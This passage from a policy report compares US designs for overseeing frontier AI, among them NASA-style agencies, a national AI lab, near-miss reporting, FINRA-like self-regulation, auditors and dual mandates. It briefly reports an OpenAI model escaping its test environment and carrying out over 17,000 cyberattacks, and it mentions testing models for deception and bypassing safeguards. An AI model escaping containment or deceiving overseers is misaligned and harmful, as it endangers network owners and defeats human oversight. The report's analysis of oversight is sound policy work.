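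Their programme has seven parts. It would help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices teach farmers new methods. It would also develop civilian uses in fields such as education and health care, and pay for research that companies neglect, for work on safety and security, and for new sources of data and electricity. The last part is diplomacy with China, which they think a peaceful, scientific programme would make easier.

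The argument about trust is persuasive, but the one about diplomacy needs qualifying, because Apollo was also a race. President Kennedy told NASA's administrator privately in November 1962 that he was "not that interested in space" and wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. Still, a civilian programme leaves more room for cooperation when tensions ease. American and Soviet crews docked in orbit in 1975, and it is hard to imagine the two countries' bomb designers cooperating in this way. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

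The essay is less useful for oversight, because only one of the seven parts concerns safety and none gives the government power over a company. Chessen and Martell were choosing a model for building AI, as are most people who invoke Apollo.

### The National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* comes closest to a working design for the testing side. It proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research and development centre. A university or nonprofit runs such a centre under a long-term government contract, so its staff are not civil servants and federal pay limits do not apply in the same way. New PhDs who join an AI company often earn twice the limit for most government workers, and senior researchers can earn five times as much or more.

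NASA has a well-known centre of this kind, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which Caltech manages. NASA decided on another Mars rover, and the laboratory built and operated Perseverance. The federation wants a similar relationship for AI, in which Commerce would set the questions and the AI centre would choose the methods.

The laboratory would develop better ways to measure what models can do and to check whether those measurements predict behaviour in real use. It would look for security flaws in American and foreign models, respond quickly to new dangers and advise Commerce on which AI technology needs export controls. It would not have to train a leading model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Experiments on models that others have already trained require only millions of dollars' worth of computing a year.

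The federation describes a pilot and a full version. The pilot would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

The laboratory would be easier to create than a new agency because Commerce could set it up under existing purchasing rules. Commerce would still need money from Congress and would have to show that no existing centre could do the work. Recent centres took about 18 months to establish, and AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

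A bigger problem is that the laboratory, like the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have no right to examine a model its developer wants to keep private. A commerce secretary who disliked its findings could also give it different questions the following year.

### How Congress built NASA

Congress created NASA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower asked for a civilian space agency the following April, signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July 1958 and saw NASA open on 1 October. The main features of its design were these:

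- **An existing research body.** NASA took over the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which had about 8,000 employees and large laboratories in Virginia, Ohio and California. It acquired the Jet Propulsion Laboratory from the Army that December. The Army held on to Wernher von Braun's rocket team until 1960.
- **Civilian control, with an exception for defence.** U.S. Congress' *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1958) declared that space activities should serve "peaceful purposes for the benefit of all mankind". The Pentagon kept weapons, military operations and the research they needed, and the president settled disputes about who did what.
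- **A single head.** An unpaid committee had run NACA. Eisenhower's budget office wanted one person who would answer to the president, so the act put an administrator in charge, whom the president appoints from civilian life and the Senate confirms.
- **Open publication.** NASA had to give its results the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination".
- **A council in the White House.** The president chaired a National Aeronautics and Space Council, whose members included the secretaries of state and defense and the heads of NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission.

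According to the National Park Service, Eisenhower chose a civilian agency to show the world that American work in space was peaceful and to reduce rivalry between the Army, Navy and Air Force, whose rocket programmes competed for money and staff. Government agencies have a similar rivalry over AI today, as the 2026 struggle between Commerce and the intelligence agencies showed.

The original design included a White House council to coordinate space policy as well as an agency, so a country that copied it faithfully would not have to choose between an agency and a czar. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, pushed for the council, but Eisenhower saw little need for it and seldom used it. Kennedy put Johnson in charge of it when Johnson became vice president, and Nixon abolished it in 1973. AI probably needs a coordinator more than space did, because almost every department uses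 AI, while few departments launched rockets.

The exception for defence was also broad in practice. The New Atlantis notes that most early American space launches were military. The CIA and the Air Force ran a spy-satellite programme and told the public that it was scientific research. NASA sometimes helped with such cover stories. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, NASA announced that one of its weather-research aircraft had gone missing. A civilian AI agency would likewise work beside secret programmes, and it would need firm rules against letting them use its name as cover.

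NASA opened two months after the act because thousands of engineers changed employer. The Commerce Department's testing centre is too small to give a new agency the same quick start. The agency would have to recruit most of its AI experts or take them from the Energy Department's laboratories, which would probably resist, as the Army did.

### What the government would gain

Supporters of a public AI agency can point to the government's dependence on companies for its knowledge of AI, which commentators with different politics agree is a weakness. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, says that federal agencies lacked the staff, mandate and technical ability to foresee trends such as AI's growing demand for electricity. A Federal News Network commentary from October 2026, *AI safety depends on government capacity.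 Washington is weakening it*, calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once.

If a company reports that its new model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous virus, a government without its own biologists and AI researchers cannot easily tell whether the company asked the right questions. Researchers who spend years on such tests would know, for example, that a model sometimes fails because the tester gave it poor instructions, and their agency could repeat the test with better instructions.

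The government already has some access to models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A larger staff could make much better use of such agreements, even without new legal power.

An agency could also build facilities that no single company has much reason to provide for its rivals. NACA did this for aircraft makers with its wind tunnels. In the late 1920s its engineers used one to design a cover for air-cooled engines that greatly reduced drag, and manufacturers soon adopted it. An AI agency might build a computing centre, cut off from the internet, where testers could let a model try to attack copies of bank or hospital networks. Small developers and universities could use it too.

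Researchers at an agency with a public mission could spend ten years on a problem that would never make a company money. They could also publish an embarrassing result about a popular product, if their superiors allowed it. A duty to publish like the one in the Space Act would have made the Commerce Department centre's recent silence harder to defend.

NASA has not always fulfilled that duty. Between 2001 and 2004, it interviewed more than 20,000 airline pilots about safety problems. When the Associated Press asked for the results, NASA refused, partly because they might damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, reversed the decision after the AP revealed the refusal in October 2007, but NASA released only part of the data. An AI agency that relied on companies' goodwill for access would be even more tempted to protect them. Congress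 could reduce the temptation by setting a deadline for publishing each result and listing the few permitted reasons for withholding one.

### NASA does not license rockets

An agency with only NASA's powers could not stop a dangerous AI model, because NASA has no comparable power over private spaceflight. Congress has kept research separate from regulation since 1958. On 23 August that year, less than four weeks after signing the Space Act, Eisenhower signed a law creating the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to regulate flying. The main reason for the law was a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon, which killed 128 people.

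To launch the first privately funded American rocket to reach space, in 1982, a Texas company had to seek permission from several agencies because none was in charge of private launches. Congress gave the job to the Transportation Department in 1984, and the FAA has done it since 1995. NASA would have been an awkward choice, since its space shuttle was competing with private rockets to launch satellites.

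For example, NASA is paying SpaceX to turn its Starship rocket into a Moon lander, so it has a strong interest in seeing Starship fly. In April 2023 the first complete Starship blew up over the Gulf of Mexico, after its engines had thrown chunks of concrete across the launch site. The FAA grounded Starship until November while SpaceX investigated and made changes, and NASA had no power to order or end that delay.

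NASA has power as a customer. Before SpaceX could carry astronauts regularly to the International Space Station, it had to meet NASA's detailed requirements for its capsule, and NASA's engineers checked the work for years. But that power comes from a contract. SpaceX has since sold flights in the same kind of capsule to private customers, and those flights don't need NASA's approval when they don't go to the station.

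An AI agency copied from NASA would have much the same limits:

| Task | What NASA does | What a similar AI agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests its own craft, and other people's by agreement | Test any published model, but an unreleased one only if the developer agreed |
| Setting standards | Sets requirements for craft it buys or flies on | Set requirements for models it buys, and publish advice for everyone else |
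| Approving or blocking | Decides whether its own missions fly | Refuse to use a model, but not stop its release |
| Investigating incidents | Investigates accidents on its own missions | Investigate its own incidents, and a company's only by consent |
| Safety research | Runs laboratories and publishes results | Do the same, with computing centres in place of wind tunnels |
| Coordination | Takes part in a White House council | Advise other agencies, but not direct them |

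A research agency and a regulator can work very well together. In August 1985 a sudden downdraught near Dallas brought down a Delta airliner, and 137 people died. NASA and the FAA began a joint programme the next year to detect such winds. The FAA then required airlines to install warning equipment, while NASA's pilots flew a Boeing 737 through storms in 1991 and 1992 to test sensors that could detect the danger ahead. NASA could have invented the sensors without the FAA, but it had no authority to require airlines to buy them.

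Congress could give an AI agency more power than NASA has. For instance, it could require companies to submit their models to the agency for testing but leave the decision to block a model to Commerce or a court. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would move in this direction by putting evaluations in the Energy Department. A right of access to models would make the agency far more useful, but it would also make it somewhat closer to a regulator.

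### A reporting system for near misses

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System would adapt quite well to AI. Since 1976 it has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others.

The system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United told its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

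The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish people who used it. Pilots were reluctant to trust the promise because the agency collecting reports of their mistakes could also suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had aviation experts but no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports instead.

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, sends NASA a description of what happened. Analysts read it and may phone the pilot with questions. They then date-stamp the part of the form with the pilot's name, return it to the pilot, and remove names and other identifying details from the report. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The report then goes into a public database.

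The FAA gives pilots a reason to file reports. It may not use the reports to punish them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported the event within ten days, as long as the mistake was not deliberate and the pilot has a clean recent record. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

AI developers could use something similar. An engineer might discover that a test model had reached the internet through a badly configured server without doing harm. The company now might fix the server and tell nobody, and a rival could make the same mistake a month later. A neutral agency could warn every developer within days without naming the company.

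Jay Clayton's task force is building a reporting channel that resembles the FAA's 1975 programme, because the reports would go to officials who have threatened companies that report late. Threats may suit serious incidents, which companies should have to report under their own names, but they are a poor way to learn about near misses that nobody outside the company would otherwise notice.

Three things would make an AI version harder to run:

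- Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so removing the company's name may not hide which one it was. The agency might have to publish only the general lesson, or wait until it could combine several reports.
- Pilots want protection from the FAA, but no federal agency can yet punish an AI developer for most safety failures. A promise to waive penalties is worth little when there are none, so the system would work best alongside a regulator.
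- Pilots mostly report their own errors. AI engineers might be exposing their employer's, and would need legal protection against dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Even a successful reporting system would not show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. But the executive branch could start with a basic version without waiting for a new agency.

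### Can a government agency keep up with private companies?

In 1958 the government led spaceflight technology. It had paid for almost all the rockets and employed or hired most of the people who understood them. Companies built much of the hardware for Apollo, but the government planned and scheduled the work and seldom bought anything off the shelf. Private companies lead AI today, and a few commercial laboratories employ most of the leading researchers. The economist Sebastien Laye emphasised this difference in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). He described a forecasting workshop where experts doubted that the government could manage AI development directly as it had managed its Cold War projects.

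Chessen and Martell thought training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027, as much as a year of a programme on Apollo's scale. An agency that tried to build its own frontier model could spend its entire budget and still fall behind.

The think tank AII (2025) argues that private companies now outdo the government in spaceflight on cost, efficiency and innovation, and that NASA is increasingly out of place. Manhattan Institute's *U.S. Space Policy* concludes that if NASA stopped building its own vehicles, it would have more resources for basic research, planning missions and space science. An AI agency needs a similar focus, and could leave companies to build models while it concentrates on studying them.

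NACA, the body that NASA absorbed, is a better precedent for an AI agency than Apollo. NACA never tried to compete with the private companies, such as Boeing and Douglas, that designed and built American airliners. It tested wing shapes and engines and published the results for more than 40 years, at a small fraction of what Apollo later cost. It paid little attention to jet engines while British and German engineers were developing them, but manufacturers and the armed forces still relied on its data.

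Laye's own proposal copies Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme in which the government helped companies develop and make Covid-19 vaccines. The government would define goals and tests, pay for some ambitious research and protect companies from spies. This fits an industry led by private firms better than Apollo does. But Laye wants the programme to speed AI up. The government's offer to buy vaccines also gave their makers a reason to cooperate that might not apply to safety tests, and a separate regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, still decided whether each vaccine could be used.

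The government's lack of a technical lead is a good argument against a national project to build AI, but a much weaker one against a public laboratory that tests it. Getting access to models would be a harder problem for such a laboratory. NACA, NASA's predecessor, could borrow an aircraft from the Army or buy one and put it in a wind tunnel. An AI agency could buy the use of a released model, but if the model were closed, the agency would see only its answers and not its weights. It could not study an unreleased model at all unless the developer agreed or Congress gave it a right of access, which NASA has never needed.

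## No new agency: existing offices and an industry-funded standards body

Many officials and AI executives do not want a large new agency. They expect existing regulators to handle most uses of AI. For frontier models, some would add a private standards body that AI companies fund and the government supervises, an arrangement American stockbrokers have had since the 1930s.

### The case against a new agency

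Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, told CNBC on 11 May 2026 that nobody in the White House wanted to "bring in a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says*. He said officials were instead working with companies to make sure new models would not cause extreme harm. This was something of a retreat for Hassett, who CSIS noted had earlier floated licensing AI models as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines.

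In July, President Trump told a reporter "We're looking at controls", but added that he did not want America to come second to China (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*). On 14 September, he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). In another post that day, he asked why industry leaders wanted regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Schwartz (2026), in *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails*). He did not mention an agency in these remarks, but they suggest he is unlikely to support creating one.

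Opponents of an agency have better arguments than these. Existing regulators know things about their industries that AI specialists would take years to learn. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, and its doctors can judge how many missed tumours are too many. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The federal road-safety agency already had the power to demand crash reports, and it later fined Cruise $1.5 million for filing some that left out the dragging.

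Regulators could also do more with powers they already have. The Daily Signal's *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities* (2026) suggested making safety tests a condition of government contracts and having the Federal Trade Commission revise its guidance on unfair and deceptive practices.

The argument about China depends on how slow the new agency would be. A 30-day review would delay each model by about a month, while one as slow as reactor licensing would leave American companies unable to compete. Trump exaggerated the contrast when he told Mitchell's outlet that China has "virtually no controls". Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a government security assessment before offering most chatbots to the public, although the authorities there care a great deal about political content.

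A president could also use an agency to punish companies he dislikes. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, the president can dismiss the head of any federal agency except the Federal Reserve, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). Even a threat from a regulator can be enough to make a company act. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened ABC over a remark by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and the network took Kimmel's show off the air for several days, although the commission never issued an order.

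But a president can put pressure on AI companies without a new agency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models. After the White House shelved its modest draft order in May, an article in Lawfare argued that opposing any settled role for the government was self-defeating. That seems right, because without settled rules companies have to negotiate with officials in private.

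*AI godfathers converge on regulations* (Axios, 2026) reports that some of those officials privately admitted a completely hands-off approach was untenable. It also found that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing before release. The industry-funded standards body is the main attempt to provide that testing without a new bureaucracy.

### How FINRA regulates brokers

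The usual model for an industry-funded standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, watches markets for manipulation, licenses brokers and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

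A new brokerage would deal with FINRA like this:

1. **Joining.** Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. The firm's brokers must also pass qualifying exams.
2. **Following the rules.** When FINRA wants a new rule, its board approves a draft and sends it to the SEC, which asks the public for comments. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve or reject the rule, and can extend this to 240. It can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself.
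3. **Examinations.** FINRA's examiners inspect the firm's records and question its staff, typically every one to four years, depending on how risky the business looks.
4. **Penalties.** If examiners find a violation, the firm usually settles. Otherwise a panel hears the case and can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Expulsion is a severe punishment because a firm outside FINRA can hardly do business with the public. Most penalties are much milder. FINRA imposed its largest penalty to that date in June 2021, when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for outages and misleading information and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million. A month later, Robinhood's market value was roughly $30 billion.

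### What an AI version would copy

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, a lawyer who has worked at the White House budget office, proposed a body like FINRA for AI. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the idea in June. Google would leave everyday uses of AI to existing laws, amended where necessary, and give only frontier models a special regulator.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, drew much more attention to the idea on 14 July with his own version. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily let it test those models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would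 have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States.

The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and a model's attempts to deceive people or bypass its safeguards. Hassabis proposes updating them perhaps every three months and keeping some secret from developers.

The fullest design is in Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, which relies on an act of Congress.

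| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Thomas's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Almost all firms that trade securities for the public | Nobody at first; later, developers of any frontier model offered in the US | American developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Who controls the rules | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | The standards body, under federal oversight | The body, with a government supervisor's approval; the supervisor can write a rule if the body fails to |
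| Main check | Examinations of firms | Tests of models before release | Tests of models, and audits of how developers train and use them |
| Main penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No access to the US market, once tests are compulsory | Extra tests or monitoring; the supervisor can fine a company or suspend a model |
| Who pays | Members | Mostly the industry | Providers of computing power, who pass on the cost |

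FINRA's examiners mostly check whether a firm followed a rule, such as keeping customers' money separate from its own. An AI examiner would have to decide whether a new model is dangerous, and nobody yet knows how to measure that well. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy therefore want the standards body to certify a company's methods, keep monitoring its models, and admit that early results are provisional.

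Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown in AI development if necessary. Competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, which is one reason Thomas wants Congress to write an exception for cooperation on safety.

### What happened to the plan

Hassabis wanted the body to start work "before year-end" (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). According to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and even David Sacks saw merit in it.

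Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. The version of the article in Claims Journal adds that officials had not decided how to pay for the regulator, what tests it would use or what exactly the SEC would do.

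The SEC was an odd choice for AI because its authority over FINRA comes from securities law, which does not cover the safety of AI models. Kahn writes that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise self-regulatory bodies, but Thomas lists similar bodies in futures trading, electricity and horse racing that have other supervisors. Thomas also doubts that the SEC has the technical experts or secure facilities to judge tests for biological weapons. He would build a supervisor from part of the Commerce Department's testing centre.

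By late August the administration had circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort had stalled (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Tech Policy Press reported that Sacks had worried in the spring that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory. Hassabis's plan was meant to have that result. It is unclear whether this objection stalled the order.

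On 25 September Trump announced that Bessent would stay at the Treasury rather than become AI czar, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). Four days later the companies signed the voluntary accord, which provides for outside evaluators but no common body to supervise them. The administration had not created such a body by early December.

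### Independent standards and auditors

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, does not want federal officials to control the standards. He argues that AI companies already have many of the internal processes that regulation needs. Microsoft, for instance, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent person checks that such reviews happened as the companies describe. Gadinis wants a written standard for frontier developers and a corps of auditors to check that developers follow it.

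His model is accounting, where professional bodies set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. The profession ran the committee itself until the SEC refused to recognise its standards without reform. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to firms, and today more than 140 jurisdictions require its standards.

This history shows that a private body can write rules that governments trust, but also that much depended on the SEC, which could withhold something the accountants wanted. The law requires American companies that sell shares to the public to have their accounts audited. Even then, auditors approved Enron's accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001, and Congress responded by creating a board under the SEC to inspect the auditors. A similar system for AI would probably need a government supervisor too.

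Companies also choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

There is good evidence that this can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers changed several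 things at once, random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. The audits were also mandatory, whereas an AI company could stay out of the clearinghouse.

American politics may be a bigger obstacle than the design. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign credit-rating agencies to certain bonds, because issuers were shopping for good ratings. The final law ordered a study first, and the SEC never adopted the system.

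### NIST as the national hub

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) wants NIST to become the country's hub for AI measurement and standards. *A New Endless Frontier* (SCSP, 2026) presents this proposal as part of a series on old institutions that need a new mission in the age of AI.

A hub would make it easier to rely on existing regulators. If the FDA and the banking agencies each wrote their own test for whether a model leaks personal data, a company might pass one and fail the other for no good reason. NIST could develop one test, and each regulator could decide how much leakage to accept in its own field.

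NIST's tests of face-recognition software show how useful measurement can be without regulatory power. In 2019 NIST examined 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that many wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Customers could then compare products, and developers could see what to fix. But Amazon, whose software some police had used, did not submit it.

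A hub inside the Commerce Department would also depend on the administration. Kahn reports that the testing centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. Thomas would leave standards at NIST but move frontier-model testing to a separate regulator in the department.

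### Would the companies that pay control it?

FINRA's enforcement record is open to criticism. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than obeying the rules. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it.

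FINRA's predecessor did worse. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. Two years later the SEC concluded that this self-regulator had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it, and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement. The SEC did correct the problem, as defenders of self-regulation can point out, but only after two outside academics had exposed it.

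The industry could capture an AI standards body more easily than it could FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single one can dominate it, while an AI body might have five or six. Thomas's main protection against capture is a board with a majority of independent members, like FINRA's, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Each new independent member would need the support of both the industry's representatives and the existing independents. Thomas also expects companies to want their rivals scrutinised. They probably will want this when a rule hurts one company more than another, but not when a weaker rule would save all of them money.

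Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what "safe" means. This limit is a better protection than a balanced board alone, because a company gains most by influencing the definition that every later test relies on.

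Google's version is weaker on this point. Companies could respond to an auditor's findings before the report became final, and the regulator would keep the report confidential. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report might describe how to break into a system. But Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is also helping to define which harms deserve special attention.

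### What if a company refuses?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted Hassabis's voluntary start as pragmatic but told Kahn's magazine that it needs "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. FINRA can discipline brokers because they need to be members, whereas a developer could leave a voluntary AI body and go on selling its models.

The electricity industry made the change Bengio wants, but it took 37 years. Utilities set up a voluntary reliability council in 1968, after a blackout in the north-east. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where a utility had let trees grow into its power lines, and investigators found that companies had violated several of the council's standards. Congress made reliability standards compulsory in 2005.

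Defenders of a voluntary start suggest ways to discourage companies, in the meantime, from refusing to take part. Thomas would have the president sponsor an agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can protect them from antitrust lawsuits, and make compliance a condition of selling to the government. Nguyen and colleagues would use the same multi-year contracts to secure both the companies' funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Another possible inducement is protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of a certified model, though this would remove one of the company's reasons to prevent misuse.

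These measures might well persuade the companies that now want outside testing. They would work less well on a company that sold mainly to consumers or valued a few months' lead over its rivals more than its government contracts.

### Gaps between regulators

Regulators who know their sectors well can still leave important kinds of AI unaddressed. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies excluded agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, from their guidance in 2026, while state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction. Defenders of the existing system can reply that the banking agencies could change their guidance without a new law, and that a separate AI agency might give them an excuse to wait.

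That reply does not address dangers that arise before a model is used in any sector. Mitchell reported that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks. Prosecutors can investigate computer crimes afterwards, but neither the FDA nor the banking agencies were responsible for checking whether OpenAI's test environment was secure. Hassabis's reviews might also have missed the problem, because they would begin at most 30 days before release. Thomas's examiners could have looked earlier, because their audits would cover training and models that a company uses only internally.

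## Mission: can one body both promote AI and police it?

An examiner who finds a serious fault in a leading American model has to decide how long to hold it back while Chinese developers catch up. Some designs for AI oversight would give this decision to a body that must also keep the country ahead. The Super Intelligence Force has both tasks, and so would the national project that Gladstone AI proposed. Khanna's licensing agency would have only the safety task, and other parts of government would support the industry.

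A dual mandate is a legal duty both to promote an industry and to police it. Its defenders can argue that losing the lead in AI to China is a danger too, so one body should weigh it against the dangers of AI itself. Critics reply that officials who want an industry to grow will find reasons to overlook its faults. The United States has combined the two roles several times, with nuclear power, aviation, offshore oil and the space shuttle.

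### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to run the nuclear weapons programme. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. The AEC's five commissioners then had to both encourage utilities to build reactors and decide whether each reactor was safe.

The AEC lost public trust partly because of how it handled bad news. In 1957 it published a study estimating that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Experts updated the study for larger reactors in 1964 and 1965 and estimated as many as 45,000 deaths, but the AEC did not release the update until 1973. At public hearings that began in 1972, several scientists from the AEC's own laboratories doubted that its standards for emergency cooling were adequate.

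By then the AEC had tried to separate regulation from promotion internally. It put regulation under a separate director in 1961 and moved the regulatory staff to a different site in 1963. But both sides still reported to the same commissioners, and in 1973 the AEC itself asked for a legal split. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-438* (1974) declared that separating licensing from the AEC's other functions was in the public interest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department took over development. The law also called for an orderly separation with adequate technical resources, which suggests that lawmakers worried about losing expertise.

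The NRC was slow to drop the AEC's habits, because much of its first staff had done the same work there. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry under John Kemeny found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's regulation. By 2024 Congress was worried instead that the NRC was too restrictive, and told it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

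### The Federal Aviation Administration

The 1958 law that created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required it to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* that critics attacked this combination after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board.

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, gave an example of the problem in the Congressional Record (1996). If an FAA official believed that better flight data recorders would greatly improve safety but cost a great deal, the agency's dual mandate required the official to weigh the benefit against the expense to the industry. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña had already asked Congress to make the FAA's primary mission "safety and only safety", according to the Congressional Record.

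The change that followed was much smaller. A section of U.S. Congress' *104th Congress Public Law 264* called "Elimination of dual mandate" made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce. It struck out the word "promoting" in one place but kept "encouraging" beside it, and another section of the law still had a title beginning "Promotion of civil aeronautics". The House and Senate negotiators said they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, but wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict.

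In August 1997, ten months after the new law, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reported that the crash had resulted from a fire in the cargo hold, started by badly packed oxygen generators. It blamed the airline, a maintenance contractor and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds. The board had recommended this equipment after a similar fire in 1988, but the FAA decided that the benefits did not justify the cost.

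That decision closely resembles Wyden's example. However, a regulator with no duty to promote anything would still have to compare costs with benefits, as Sunstein's AI commission generally would. The FAA reversed its decision in 1998 and ordered airlines to install the equipment, probably more because of the crash than because of the new wording.

Flying became much safer over the next two decades, but the 1996 law had little to do with it. Much of the improvement came through a joint group in which the FAA and the industry studied the causes of crashes and agreed on remedies. The 737 MAX crashes later showed that the FAA could still defer too much to a manufacturer, even with safety as its highest priority.

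### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their income and inspected their rigs. The Interior Department created it in 1982 after critics complained that the US Geological Survey was neglecting revenue collection in favour of science.

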